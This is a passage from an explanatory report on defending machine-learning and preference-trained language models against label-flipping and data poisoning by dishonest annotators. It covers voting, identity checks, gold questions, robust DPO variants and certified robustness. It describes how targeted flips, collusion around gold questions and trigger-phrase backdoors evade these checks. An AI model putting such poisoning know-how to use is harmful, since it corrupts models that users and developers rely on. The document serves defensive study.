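| Judgements, before any expert review | 120,000 | About 106,000 |
| Pairs sent to experts | 0 | About 660 |
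| Error rate, all honest | 6% | 3% |
| Error rate with an attacker in one of the first seats | 28% | 17% |

The second method costs less and produces fewer errors. Its weak point is the first pair of annotators, because nobody else sees the item if they agree. If 5% of annotators are malicious and items are assigned at random, both annotators in the first pair will be attackers on 0.25% of items.

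The developer can protect particular items further by sending them to new annotators even when the first pair agreed. Good candidates are labels that strongly influence important predictions, which influence functions can help find, and labels in small slices, where an attacker needs the fewest flips. For the accounting product in the earlier example, five extra votes on each of its 120 pairs would require 600 more judgements. The new annotators should come from outside the original group, or the same colluders may vote again.

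Experts are useful for settling factual disputes, but on questions of taste they only add another opinion. Each expert also decides cases alone, so an attacker who becomes one no longer needs accomplices. Having two experts judge each tied pair separately would prevent this, and with only about 660 ties it would add few judgements.

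## How can a pipeline verify who is labelling and whether they are reliable?

Authentication can show that a real person opened an account, that the same person is using it now, and that they have no other account. That person may still be dishonest. A specialist with a verified passport can flip every label on their topic. Identity checks are useful mainly because they support other defences, especially voting, which fails if one person casts several of the votes.

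### Identity checks at sign-up and during work

| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document and live selfie at sign-up | A real person, matching the document, opened the account | Who uses the account afterwards |
| Repeat selfie or login check during work | That person was present at that moment | Who chose the answers |
| Search for the same face, document or bank account elsewhere | The person probably has no second account | Whether they are working with other people |

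Labelling companies say they do much of this. TELUS Digital's *Fraud prevention best practices when crowdsourcing AI data* claims that the company verifies contributors' documents, runs anti-money-laundering checks and uses facial recognition with live video selfies. It says the company also monitors contributors' internet addresses and re-verifies contributors after they start work. The document is marketing and gives no figures on how many impostors pass or how many honest people fail.

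Repeating identity checks after sign-up matters because people sell or lend accounts. TELUS Digital describes operators who hire poor people to do the work for a fraction of the pay, and groups who share one account. In both cases, the account holder can pass the sign-up check and then give someone else the password.

Remote checks must also cope with faked video. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written mainly for US government services, set out how to verify an applicant's identity. Their latest revision adds controls against deepfakes and injection attacks, in which a fraudster feeds false video into the checking software in place of the camera feed. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that assessors now have criteria for certifying services against the new rules.

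When the labeller is an AI, a developer can record which model produced each label and which version of the instructions it followed. That record would reveal whether someone had quietly swapped the model or edited its prompt.

### Why voting needs one account per person

Suppose a pipeline has 500 honest annotators who are right 85% of the time, and software assigns the items at random. The earlier voting calculations imply that an attacker needs about 41% of the votes to make half the merged labels wrong, so one person would need 350 accounts. A patient attacker could open that many if each takes only an email address, but would have to recruit or impersonate 350 people if each account needs a different face and identity document.

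Identity checks give much weaker protection in a small pool. With five honest specialists, four extra accounts are enough, and an attacker may well find three accomplices. Identity checks also make bans effective, since someone who loses an account can't simply open another.

### Detecting linked accounts

Platforms can also look for accounts that behave as if one person controls them. In the usual fraud, according to the 2022 survey *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing*, one operator runs many accounts that submit the same random answers, and the platform then rejects the honest workers who disagree. *Sybil Defense in Crowdsourcing Platforms* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives a six-question example with two honest workers and three fake accounts, whose shared answers form the majority. An honest worker who answers all six questions correctly matches the majority on only two, while a fake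 account with two correct answers matches it on all six.

Their method compares every pair of accounts. If two accounts have n items in common, agree on a of them and disagree on d, their similarity is

R(n) × (a − d) / n, where R(n) = 2 / (1 + θ⁻ⁿ) − 1.

R(n) gives less weight to pairs of accounts that share few items. With θ set to 1.3, it is 0.13 for one shared item, 0.37 for three and almost 1 for 25. The software groups similar accounts and tests each group on gold questions. Because it pools the group's answers, a few gold questions can expose a whole group, even if each account has answered only one or two.

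This works on accounts that copy one another throughout. Two colluders who cooperate on a single topic look almost normal. Suppose they share 200 items, including five targets, and honest pairs agree 73% of the time. Their similarity would be about 0.47, compared with 0.46 for an honest pair, and chance alone typically moves the similarity by 0.06. Yuan and colleagues exclude strategic attackers from their analysis and suggest that catching them would take other evidence, such as user profiles. Shared devices or bank accounts could reveal a link that isn't visible in the answers, though they could also belong to a family or an internet café.

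### Gold questions

Gold questions test what an annotator does, which identity checks can't. But they catch a targeted attacker only if they cover the target. Suppose an annotator flips a share f of the items on one topic and labels everything else correctly. If they see t gold questions on that topic and can't recognise them, the chance that they get at least one wrong is

1 − (1 − f)ᵗ.

When t is zero, the chance is also zero, however many gold questions cover other topics. The table uses the earlier example of an annotator who labels 1,000 items, 25 of them on the target topic, and flips 20 of those 25.

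| Gold questions the annotator sees | Expected number on the topic | Chance of at least one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100, none on the topic | 0 | 0% |
| 32, spread at random | 0.8 | 48% |
| 100, spread at random | 2.5 | 87% |
| 10, all on the topic | 10 | Almost 100% |

The figure of 32 comes from *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), which suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the number of gold questions should be about the square root of the number of labels a worker provides.

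However, platforms rarely remove an annotator for one wrong answer. If honest annotators miss 5% of gold questions, 81% of them will get at least one of the 32 wrong. Figure Eight, a labelling platform, required only 70% accuracy by default, on at least four gold questions. When the 32 gold questions are spread at random, the attacker gets less than one extra question wrong on average and passes easily.

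Ten gold questions on the targeted topic distinguish this attacker from honest annotators far better. A rule that flags anyone who gets three or more wrong would almost always catch the attacker and would flag about 1% of honest annotators. However, the developer has to guess the topic first or pay for gold questions on every topic worth attacking.

Gold questions are harder to choose for preference labels. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that they need answers nobody would dispute and must look like ordinary items. They suggest selecting the pairs on which a reward model is most confident, then having experts review them. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model agreed with the human label on over 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth.

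An experiment with 90 annotators on the recruitment site Prolific compared two kinds of test question: clear-cut pairs disguised as ordinary work, and obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. The disguised pairs were better at distinguishing annotators who did well on the rest of the work from those who did badly. But an attacker who flips only close calls, as in the RLHFPoison attack, would answer the clear-cut pairs honestly, so these pairs would not expose the attacker even if they covered the targeted topic.

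### When annotators can recognise the gold questions

Gold questions are expensive to write, so a platform reuses a small set. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that workers who pool information about their tasks can often tell which questions are gold. A targeted attacker who knew this could answer the gold questions on the target topic correctly and flip the labels on the other questions about that topic.

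The researchers simulated the scheme on records of real crowdsourcing jobs, assuming that every worker colluded and put effort only into suspected gold questions. In the first job, which had 336 workers, the colluders finished in as little as a fifth of the usual time, and their average accuracy stayed above the 70% pass mark. In a second job, they saved about half the time and lost 4% in accuracy. If only a tenth of the workers colluded, the time saved would be negligible, so the scheme is less useful to a few attackers in a large workforce.

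Real workers behaved better than the simulated ones. Checco and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 244 workers, some of whom saw a marker on every gold question. Those who did spent longer on the marked questions but didn't neglect the others, and overall accuracy rose from 79.4% to 87.3%. The workers knew that whoever set the task had supplied the markers, which may have encouraged good behaviour.

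The remedies are costly or only partly effective:

- Raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% makes them harder to recognise, but would add an estimated 54% to the labelling bill.
- Showing the least-used gold questions first made no significant difference in simulation.
- Generating fresh gold questions by program would help if they differed enough from one another, but designing them takes work.
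- Keeping fewer annotators for longer reduces repetition. It also gives each of them a larger share of the labels, which makes it easier for one person to control a topic.

A developer can prevent annotators from recognising test items by waiting until the labels arrive to choose which ones to check. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* mentions having experts validate selected answers as an alternative to preparing gold questions in advance.

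*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) proves that a small number of the developer's own judgements can be enough to find good items, even when most raters are dishonest, collude and know how the honest ones behave. But the guarantee only covers average quality. If a developer keeps the best half of the items and tolerates an average loss of 5%, up to 2.5% of all the items could be worthless and still be kept. The 120 messages in the earlier spam example were 1.2% of the data, so an attacker could corrupt all of them without breaking the guarantee.

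### Reputation scores

Platforms also keep long-term records of workers, often as an approval rate, the share of a worker's past tasks that clients approved. Jin, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *RCTD*, call these rates inflated and noisy. Clients may approve poor work to avoid trouble, and new workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large crowdsourcing site, start at 100%.

They propose replacing the raw approval rate with the Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate that allows for short records. At a one-sided confidence level of 95%, five approvals out of five count as 65%, and 1,000 out of 1,000 count as 99.7%. When merging answers, their software also penalises weights that rank annotators very differently from their approval records, so new accounts can't become the most trusted group just by agreeing with each other. In tests on four real datasets under simulated Sybil attacks, the method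 recovered correct answers more accurately than competing methods.

It gives less protection against someone who bought an old account or spent months doing honest work. As the earlier example of a highly rated attacker showed, a good record can make a few deliberate flips more powerful.

An insider can also raise an accomplice's score. *AVeCQ* (2023), a system that lets workers stay anonymous while carrying a quality score between jobs, has this weakness because each worker checks only their own updates and has no reason to complain about an increase. A developer could reduce the risk by basing scores on work for several independent clients, or by auditing sudden rises as well as falls.

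### Paying people to be honest

Bonuses can make careless work unprofitable. Liu and colleagues analyse a contract that pays a base wage plus a bonus for passing a test on gold questions. Annotators reduce their effort until they are only just likely to pass. As a result, the variance of the pass-or-fail result shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions, which is slower than the exponential rate expected from ordinary statistics. Going from 100 questions to 400 cuts the variance by a little more than half.

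Where no correct answer exists, a developer can pay annotators according to how their answers compare with other annotators' answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists several such schemes as possible ways to collect honest preference labels. The simplest, output agreement, pays a bonus whenever two annotators give the same answer. Bayesian truth serum also asks each annotator to predict the others' answers, and rewards answers that are more common than annotators predicted.

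*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proves that one scheme of this type, designed for language models, makes honesty approximately the best strategy when the pool is large and its members' prior beliefs are representative. In a large pool, a lie tailored to particular judges no longer benefits the liar. But the result applies to people who act separately and expect others to be honest, so it doesn't cover a group that has agreed on its answers.

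The financial penalty for a targeted attack would also be tiny. If honest annotators agree 73% of the time, flipping a label lowers the chance of a match by 46 percentage points. With a bonus of $0.50 per match, 20 flips would cost the attacker about $4.60. A company that wanted its product promoted could easily pay the attacker more than that.

Some annotators have a reason to lie even if nobody pays them, because they care how the model turns out. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that one such person can, in the worst case, ruin the result of an existing training method by exaggerating a preference that matters to nobody else. With k annotators, any method that removes every incentive to lie may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction.

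The paper's compromise is to estimate each annotator's preferences separately and take the median of each weight across annotators. Suppose five people's labels imply weights of 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 10 for mentioning a certain product. The average is 2.08, but the median is 0.1, so the extreme annotator has almost no effect. The method needs far more labels from each person than the 20 to 30 judgements per annotator in the NVIDIA dataset.

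### Caps on labels and votes

A simpler control is to limit how many items in a slice one person may label. In the spam example, an attacker had to flip 61 of one sender's 120 messages. If each person may label at most five of them, the attack takes 13 people. If three people vote on each message, it takes 25, because the attackers need two votes on each of the 61. Software can apply the cap to groups it can identify automatically, such as sender, product or language, so the developer doesn't have to guess which one is under attack.

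A cap does little unless each person has only one account. It is also hard to apply where expertise is scarce, since a project with two tax specialists can't spread tax questions over 25 people. The developer could instead have an outside expert check a sample of the specialists' labels.

The same idea applies to users' upvotes and downvotes. The coin-flip attack on chatbots used 200 poisoned votes. If a developer counts at most ten votes a day from each account, a single user would need 20 days to cast them. If the developer also counts at most three votes from each account on any one subject, the attacker would need 67 accounts. But chatbot accounts are much easier to open than verified annotator accounts, and few companies would ask every user for a passport. A developer could ignore votes from new accounts, but would then lose honest feedback from new users. No published study appears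 to have tested either kind of cap against targeted label flipping.

### Signed records and access to stored labels

None of these controls helps if someone changes a label after it has passed the checks. The most detailed official advice on this is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency issued with other American agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends a cryptographically signed, append-only record of changes, in which old entries can't be altered. It also recommends signing the original data and having whoever revises it sign the revision, and it lists RLHF data among the kinds to protect.

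The mechanism relies on hashes, short codes that software calculates from a file or record. Changing "spam" to "not spam" changes the code. If each entry also includes the previous entry's code, rewriting an old label causes a mismatch from that point on. Under the guidance, developers should verify the database's certificate before each training run, and stop training and audit the data if the check fails.

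Signed entries give strong protection against an intruder in the database, provided that the intruder can't also sign them. They don't stop an annotator from submitting and signing a false label, but they do help with the clean-up. For example, after a complaint about one sender's spam, the developer can see who labelled those messages and recheck that person's other labels.

Access control limits who can make a change. A NIST (2026) discussion draft on securing predictive AI proposes least privilege, the rule that people and programs get only the access their work requires. It also proposes event logging, restrictions on who can make changes, provenance records and limiting inputs to trusted sources. In a labelling pipeline, these measures could mean that reviewers can reject a label but not rewrite it, and that nobody who can edit labels can also edit the log.

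The draft is an outline, and its examples are equipment maintenance and the screening of job applicants. NIST planned a fuller version by mid-2026, with a separate volume on generative AI to follow. But the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed the January outline as the latest document when NIST updated it in October 2026. (The new name follows an executive order that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".)

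Some of the NSA guidance suits broad poisoning better than targeted flips. It suggests removing statistically unusual data points, although a flipped label on a genuine item may not look unusual. It treats sudden, large changes as more likely to indicate an attack and gradual ones as natural drift, but a successful targeted attack may barely change the usual measures. It also suggests outnumbering poisoned examples with clean ones, which in the spam example would work only if the clean ones came from the same sender. Its advice to hold user feedback, such as votes, to the same security standards as training data is sound but general.

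### What the checks cost annotators

Most of the burden of verification falls on honest people. Checco and colleagues cite research linking electronic monitoring at work to lower trust in management, and note that monitoring can also reduce effort. Annotators whose employer tracks their face, location and speed may therefore do worse work. *AVeCQ* shows that a platform can track quality without knowing annotators' names, but it gives up some protection against collusion.

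Document checks exclude people who have no passport or whose papers don't match their current name. NIST requires identity services to have a procedure for such exceptions. These services can use trusted referees, who are trained to judge the risk when an applicant doesn't meet the normal requirements, or accept someone who vouches for the applicant. Labelling companies could do the same, but an attacker could bribe a referee to approve an account.

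Automatic bans are harder to justify because attackers are rare. Suppose a check flags 80% of attackers and 1% of honest annotators. In a workforce of 6,400 with ten attackers, it would flag eight attackers and about 64 honest people. Some of those honest people might have travelled or shared a computer with a relative. Checco and colleagues warn that timing checks can also flag people who work faster than average or take extra care over a question they recognise as a test.

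A flag is therefore a better reason to recheck an annotator's labels than to close their account. The developer can leave the disputed labels out of training while a person reviews the case, and the annotator can keep working and appeal.

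## Can a model be trained to withstand flipped labels?

A model can be trained to withstand flipped labels, but so far only in small numbers. For simple image classifiers, researchers can prove that a typical prediction would stay the same if about 200 of 50,000 labels were flipped. For language models trained on preferences, there appears to be only one such proof, and it covers at most nine altered pairs. Training methods that need less compute but don't provide a proof for each prediction can handle random mistakes well, but some of them make deliberately chosen flips more harmful.

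### Cleaning the labels before training

A developer can try to repair the labels before training the model. The nearest-neighbour method that Paudice and colleagues published in 2018 finds the k items most similar to each training item. If the share of those neighbours with the most common label reaches a threshold, the item gets that label. Otherwise it keeps its own. The software can repeat this until no label changes.

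The method almost undid a broad attack on 20% of the labels, but the tests used only 100 training items at a time. When there was no attack, it slightly raised the error rate by overwriting some correct labels. A higher threshold made it less effective against the attack. The developer also needs a small set of trusted items that the attacker can't change in order to choose k.

Neighbour checks backfire when most of an item's neighbours have flipped labels, as in the earlier example of 70 flips among one sender's 120 spam messages. Suppose the software compares each message with ten others from the same sender, and the flips are scattered at random. One pass would then have the following effect.

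| Neighbours that must agree | Flips repaired | Correct labels overwritten | Wrong labels afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| 8 of 10 | About 1 | About 7 | About 76 |
| 6 of 10 | About 13 | About 30 | About 87 |

Cleaning helps the attacker in both cases, and a second pass would start from an even larger wrong majority.

The developer can avoid this by counting only verified labels as votes. *SAGE* (2026) uses similarity to verified examples to clean poisoned training data. If experts verify a random 500 of the 10,000 messages, about six will come from the targeted sender. All six will be labeled "spam", and the attacker can't outvote them by flipping more labels. With only 100 verified messages, there is a 30% chance that none comes from that sender. To protect rare topics, the developer therefore has to deliberately verify examples of each one, which is the same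 problem as with gold questions.

Similarity also predicts labels less reliably in preference data. Two messages from the same spammer nearly always deserve the same label, but two similar pairs of answers may deserve different ones, because the better answer can depend on a small detail.

### Random mistakes and chosen flips

Another approach is to leave the labels alone and change the training. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed noise-robust DPO in 2024 for preference labels that are wrong at random. The developer first estimates the share of wrong labels, ε. Let ℓ(A) be DPO's usual penalty when the label says that answer A won, and ℓ(B) the penalty when it says that B won. A pair labelled "A" then gets the penalty

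[(1 − ε) × ℓ(A) − ε × ℓ(B)] / (1 − 2ε).

With ε at 0.3, that is 1.75 × ℓ(A) − 0.75 × ℓ(B). Suppose A really is better, and 30% of labels are wrong at random. The average penalty is

0.7 × [1.75ℓ(A) − 0.75ℓ(B)] + 0.3 × [1.75ℓ(B) − 0.75ℓ(A)] = ℓ(A),

exactly what correct labels would have given.

This correction fails against an attacker because it amplifies the attack. When 30% of labels are wrong at random, the signal from the true labels falls to 40% of its strength everywhere (0.7 − 0.3), and the correction multiplies it by 2.5 to restore it. But this also multiplies the effect of every flip by 2.5. Random flips mostly cancel because they push in all directions, while an attacker's chosen flips add up because they push in the same direction.

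Yang, Xu and Lai compared noise-robust DPO with ordinary DPO on 160,000 pairs with 30% of the labels flipped. Under random flips, the noise-robust model ended up about a quarter as far from a model trained on correct labels as the ordinary DPO model did. Under flips chosen by BMP-A, the greedy attack described earlier, it ended up almost four times as far away as the ordinary DPO model.

Dr. DPO, which gives less weight to pairs that are hard for the model to fit, did about as badly. Once a model starts to learn the attacker's labels, the honest labels that contradict them become harder to fit, so Dr. DPO gives those less weight.

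### Removing the pairs that could do the most harm

Yang, Xu and Lai propose Trim-K Robust-DPO, which ranks all pairs by how much flipping their labels would shift the gradient, drops the top K and trains on the rest. It doesn't try to guess which pairs the attacker flipped. In a log-linear model, each flip causes a fixed shift of size β × ‖v‖, which depends only on how different the two answers' features are. The size is the same whichever answer the label favours, so an attacker can't hide a pair by flipping it. A softer version keeps the top K pairs but gives them less weight.

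The resulting error has two sources. The dropped pairs also contained honest information, so removing them changes the model even when nobody has attacked. And the attacker may have flipped pairs that remain. With N pairs in total and a highest remaining score of δ, those surviving flips can shift the average gradient by at most

K × δ / (N − K).

Suppose a developer has 40,000 pairs and drops 400, whose scores average 0.18, leaving a highest score of 0.16. Surviving flips can then shift the gradient by up to 0.0016. Without a defence, 400 flips could shift it by up to 0.0018, so trimming reduces the attacker's maximum by only about a tenth. The paper's general limit on the error from dropping the pairs is 0.0034, which is more than the undefended attack could cause. This is a worst case, and the real error may be much smaller. But the general formula always gives a total above the no-defence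 figure, so it puts an upper bound on the damage but doesn't prove that trimming is better than doing nothing.

The table shows when trimming helps in the experiments. It gives each model's distance from a model trained on correct labels, so lower is better. "Penalty" is an extra term that keeps the model close to its starting weights. WDPO is an existing method designed for shifts in the data, such as a change in who gives the feedback.

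| Method | No attack | Random flips | Flips on the highest-scoring pairs | Flips chosen by BMP-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Noise-robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Penalty alone | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

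Trim-K works very well when the attacker flips exactly the pairs it removes, but against BMP-A it did worse than no defence. Only 42% of the flipped pairs were among the 48,000 it dropped, so it also removed 27,768 correctly labelled pairs, and about a quarter of the remaining labels were wrong. Adding the penalty reduced the distance to 0.118, but the penalty alone reduced it to 0.130, so most of the improvement came from the penalty. WDPO, which also holds the model near its starting point, did slightly better still. Both methods make the model learn less from every label, including the flipped ones, so they also give worse results when there is no attack, as the "no attack" column shows.

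That drawback matters more when the attack is small. Yang, Xu and Lai repeated the BMP-A test on 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets, with a different distance measure.

| Dataset | 5% flipped: ordinary DPO | 5% flipped: Trim-K with penalty | 30% flipped: ordinary DPO | 30% flipped: Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.110 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.120 | 0.071 |
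| UltraFeedback | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.071 | 0.030 |

With 5% of labels flipped, the defence moved the model further from the clean one than the attack did. Most realistic attacks would flip fewer labels than that. *TPO* (2026), another robust version of DPO, also begins its tests at a high rate, 10% of pairs.

The developer must also choose K without knowing how many labels the attacker flipped. The guarantee no longer applies if K is too low, and the method discards more honest data if K is too high. Dropping 30% of the pairs from clean data, even though there were no flipped labels to remove, produced a distance of 0.018. In a test with 20% of the labels flipped, Trim-K with the penalty beat ordinary DPO at every K the team tried, but trimming without the penalty generally did worse as K rose. The team picked the best K by comparing each result with a model trained on correct labels, which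 a real developer wouldn't have. Even then, the chosen K was at least as large as the true number of flips in only 15 of 36 cases.

These results reveal little about narrow attacks. In the earlier accounting example, 30 flips among 40,000 pairs promoted one product. If impact scores are unrelated to the topic, a developer who drops the top 30 pairs has about a 2% chance of removing even one of those flips. The distance measure would probably miss such an attack too, because it averages over prompts on every subject.

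There is little evidence for models that aren't log-linear. In these models, the effect of a flip changes during training, so a score calculated at the start goes out of date. Yang, Xu and Lai tested only one small neural network, with 30% of the labels flipped. Trim-K with the penalty reduced the distance from 0.213 to 0.115, and recalculating the scores every 500 steps reduced it to 0.106. Trimming without the penalty again did worse than no defence. The team did not train a full language model, and its guarantees don't extend to one.

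### Letting many models vote

A certificate is stronger because it proves that a particular answer would stay the same after any attack up to a given size. The standard way to get one for a large classifier is partitioning, which Levine and Feizi developed in a 2021 paper. The developer divides the training items into separate groups, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote on every new input. Each label belongs to one group, so one flip can change at most one vote.

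Suppose 1,000 models vote in a spam filter with several classes, and "spam" gets 620 votes against 210 for the runner-up. Moving one vote from the leader to the runner-up narrows the gap by two, so 205 flips could leave the two classes level at 415 votes each. The certificate therefore guarantees that the answer won't change under up to 205 flips if ties go to "spam", or up to 204 if they go to the runner-up.

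The groups must not depend on the labels, or an attacker could move items between them. Small groups are also a problem, since dividing 50,000 images into 1,000 groups leaves each model with only 50 labels. Levine and Feizi therefore let every model use image features learned from the whole dataset without labels. This protects against an attacker who only flips labels, but not one who can also alter the images.

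This type of certificate doesn't require clean data. If every set of labels within 205 flips of the developer's set gives the same answer, and the attacker flipped no more than 205 labels, then the original labels would have given that answer too. It proves only that the attack didn't change the answer, which may still be wrong.

Every training method is also limited in how many flipped labels it can withstand. Suppose one sender's 120 messages resemble nothing else in the dataset. A filter that learns "spam" from 120 "spam" labels should learn "not spam" from 120 "not spam" labels. If someone flips the labels one at a time, the filter's answer must change at some point. If it changes at the 80th flip, an attacker who starts from the other end needs only 41 flips to change it back. In one direction or the other, 60 flips are always enough. The filter can be certified against 60 or more flips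 only if other messages also help to show that this sender's mail is spam, so rare, unusual topics remain the hardest to protect.

### Adding noise on purpose

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, get certificates without dividing the data. Imagine training the same classifier a huge number of times, each time flipping every label at random with probability q, and taking the most common answer. An attacker's few flips make little difference to labels that are already so noisy. If the winning answer appears in a share p of the runs, it is safe against r flips as long as

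r ≤ −ln(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) × ln((1 − q)/q)].

For an answer that wins 99% of the runs, the formula gives these certificates:

| Labels flipped at random in each run | Attacker's flips covered |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 |
| 30% | 4 |
| 40% | 19 |

More noise gives a larger certificate, but it also makes it harder for any answer to win 99% of the runs.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid carrying out all those runs by using a linear classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the training labels, like the seven-item example earlier. This lets them calculate a safe limit on p directly. On a task that separates pictures of dogs and fish, their classifier kept a certified accuracy of 81.3% against an attacker who could reduce an undefended classifier to less than 1%. Robustness reduced ordinary accuracy somewhat, to 94.5% on handwritten ones and sevens, compared with 99.1% for an undefended model.

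Earlier guarantees mostly covered average performance, so an attacker could still ruin one chosen prediction. Rosenfeld and colleagues certify each prediction separately, citing loans and parole as cases where this matters. The main restriction is that the final classifier must be linear, although it can work on features from a deep network.

### Exact certificates

One flip often isn't enough to change a model's vote, although partitioning assumes it always is. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many flips each model can withstand and then find the combination of votes that an attacker could change with the fewest flips.

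Suppose ten models vote eight to two, and ties go to the leader. The attacker has to move four votes to change the result, so the ordinary certificate covers three flips. If moving any one of the eight votes takes at least 20 flips, the attacker needs at least 80, and the certificate covers 79 flips.

Finding those numbers for an ordinary neural network is very difficult. Mohgaonkar and colleagues use a result about infinitely wide networks, which behave like simpler methods that compare each new input with the training items. With suitable training settings, the weight of each training item doesn't depend on the labels. For two classes, the score is then a weighted sum of labels, and the best attack flips the labels with the largest contributions first, as in the seven-item example. With more classes, the calculation for each model gives close upper and lower limits.

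On CIFAR-10, the median certificate was 219 flips with ten groups and 173 with 1,000, a reported gain of 26.5%. With ten groups, half of the correctly classified test images were certified to stay correctly classified after up to 219 flips, or about 0.4% of the 50,000 training labels. On handwritten digits, the median certificate was 356 flips with 12 groups and 82 with 1,200.

A single model trained on all the data sometimes did even better. On CIFAR-10, its certificates for some predictions covered up to 1,000 flips, whereas a vote among 1,000 models can certify at most 500 under the ordinary rule. Mohgaonkar and colleagues ask whether partitioning makes a robust model stronger or weaker.

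The word "exact" applies only to infinitely wide networks. For a real network whose narrowest layer has w units, the difference from an infinitely wide one shrinks roughly in proportion to ln(w)/√w, so going from 1,000 units to a million reduces it by a factor of about 16. The tested networks were also very simple. The one for CIFAR-10 had a single hidden layer, without the non-linear step that lets most networks learn complex patterns, and relied on features from a larger network trained without labels.

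### Counting annotators instead of labels

The number of dishonest annotators that a certificate for 219 flips covers depends on how many labels each one supplies. It would cover seven at 30 labels each, as in the NVIDIA preference dataset, two at 100, and none at 250.

Ordinary partitioning makes this worse by spreading each annotator's labels across many groups. If one annotator's 250 labels fall at random into 1,000 groups, they reach about 221 of them. In the vote of 620 to 210, that annotator alone could corrupt more groups than the certificate covers.

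The developer could instead put all of an annotator's labels in the same group. One dishonest annotator could then change only one vote, however many labels they flipped, and the same result of 620 to 210 would withstand 205 dishonest annotators. Both claims are inferences from the voting rule, not experimental results.

This would need at least as many annotators as groups, and the models might be less accurate because each would learn from only a few people. Three other conditions matter:

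- Every account must belong to a different person. Someone with 206 accounts in different groups would have 206 votes.
- Each label must depend on people in one group only. If three annotators vote on an item, all three must be in the same group. Merging methods that draw on everyone's answers, such as Dawid–Skene, would break the guarantee unless the developer ran them separately within each group.
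- Many annotators must cover each topic. If five specialists label all the tax questions, at most five models will learn from those labels, and the rest will have to rely on whatever they learned from other subjects.

The weighted-sum certificates can count annotators without any partitioning. In the seven-item example, no single flip could reverse the score of 0.65. But if one annotator labelled both A (0.30) and B (0.25), flipping both would lower the score by 1.10, enough to reverse it. If different people labelled A and B, and a third labelled C (0.20) and D (0.10), none of them could lower the score by more than 0.60, so no single dishonest annotator could change the answer. A developer could use this calculation to decide which items to send to different people.

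### Certificates for chatbots

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extended partitioning to language models trained on preferences. They divided the HH-RLHF dataset into 20 parts and used DPO to train a copy of the same model on each. The 20 copies then voted on every token of an answer. The researchers did this with three models of between one and four billion parameters.

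An early change to a sentence affects everything after it, so Ghitu and Wicker separate two guarantees. Stability means no attack within the limit can change any token generated so far. Validity means no such attack can make the model produce a particular harmful text. The table shows how many tokens each guarantee covered on average, with the range across the three models. The stability figures use a run-off between the two leading tokens, which worked better than a simple vote.

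| Training pairs the attacker may change | Tokens guaranteed not to change | Tokens before a chosen harmful answer becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0–8.3 | 20–25 |
| 5 | 3.2–4.5 | 18–22 |
| 9 | 0.8–1.3 | 8–9 |

Under the simple voting rule, 20 models can certify a result against at most nine changed pairs, because even a unanimous vote has a lead of only 20. That is far fewer than the thousands of flips in the answer-length attacks, and fewer than a typical NVIDIA annotator labelled. If all of an annotator's labels went to the same model, the same votes would protect against up to nine dishonest annotators, by the reasoning in the previous section.

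Ghitu and Wicker get better figures by assuming that the attacker must succeed on many prompts at once. With nine changed pairs, the validity guarantee then covered 21 to 23 tokens on average. That wouldn't reassure a developer worried about one topic, since an attacker could concentrate all nine changes on that topic. This guarantee also rules out only the texts that the developer lists, and a chatbot could recommend the attacker's accounting product in thousands of different ways.

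More copies would allow larger certificates, but every copy has to run whenever the chatbot answers. A separate test on choosing software tools used 500 models and ordinary fine-tuning instead of preferences. The median certificate covered 249 changed examples out of 50,000, but answering took 150 seconds on one graphics chip, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running the models in parallel would remove the delay without reducing the total computation.

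Voting may help in practice even where the proof no longer applies. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data so that a model would mention a chosen company or topic after a trigger phrase. In the worst case, voting among the 20 copies reduced the attack's success from 48.9% to 5.7%. Some of that drop may come from lighter training, because each copy was trained for 250 steps and the single model for 5,000. The experiment also injected text instead of only flipping labels.

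The full RLHF process, with a separate reward model followed by reinforcement learning, still seems to have no certificate. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) comes closest, with a method for certifying models that keep learning from new data. It tests the method on a linear reward model, but that model learned from helpfulness scores rather than preference pairs and was not used to train a chatbot.

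## Has it happened outside experiments?

Spammers have tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting spam as legitimate mail, so people do attack real classifiers through their labels. For language models, reporters have documented annotators who cheat for money and labelling companies that left files exposed. Security teams have also poisoned language models in demonstrations. None of these cases involves a hired annotator planting a targeted change in a deployed language model, and no confirmed case of that is widely known.

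### False reports to Gmail

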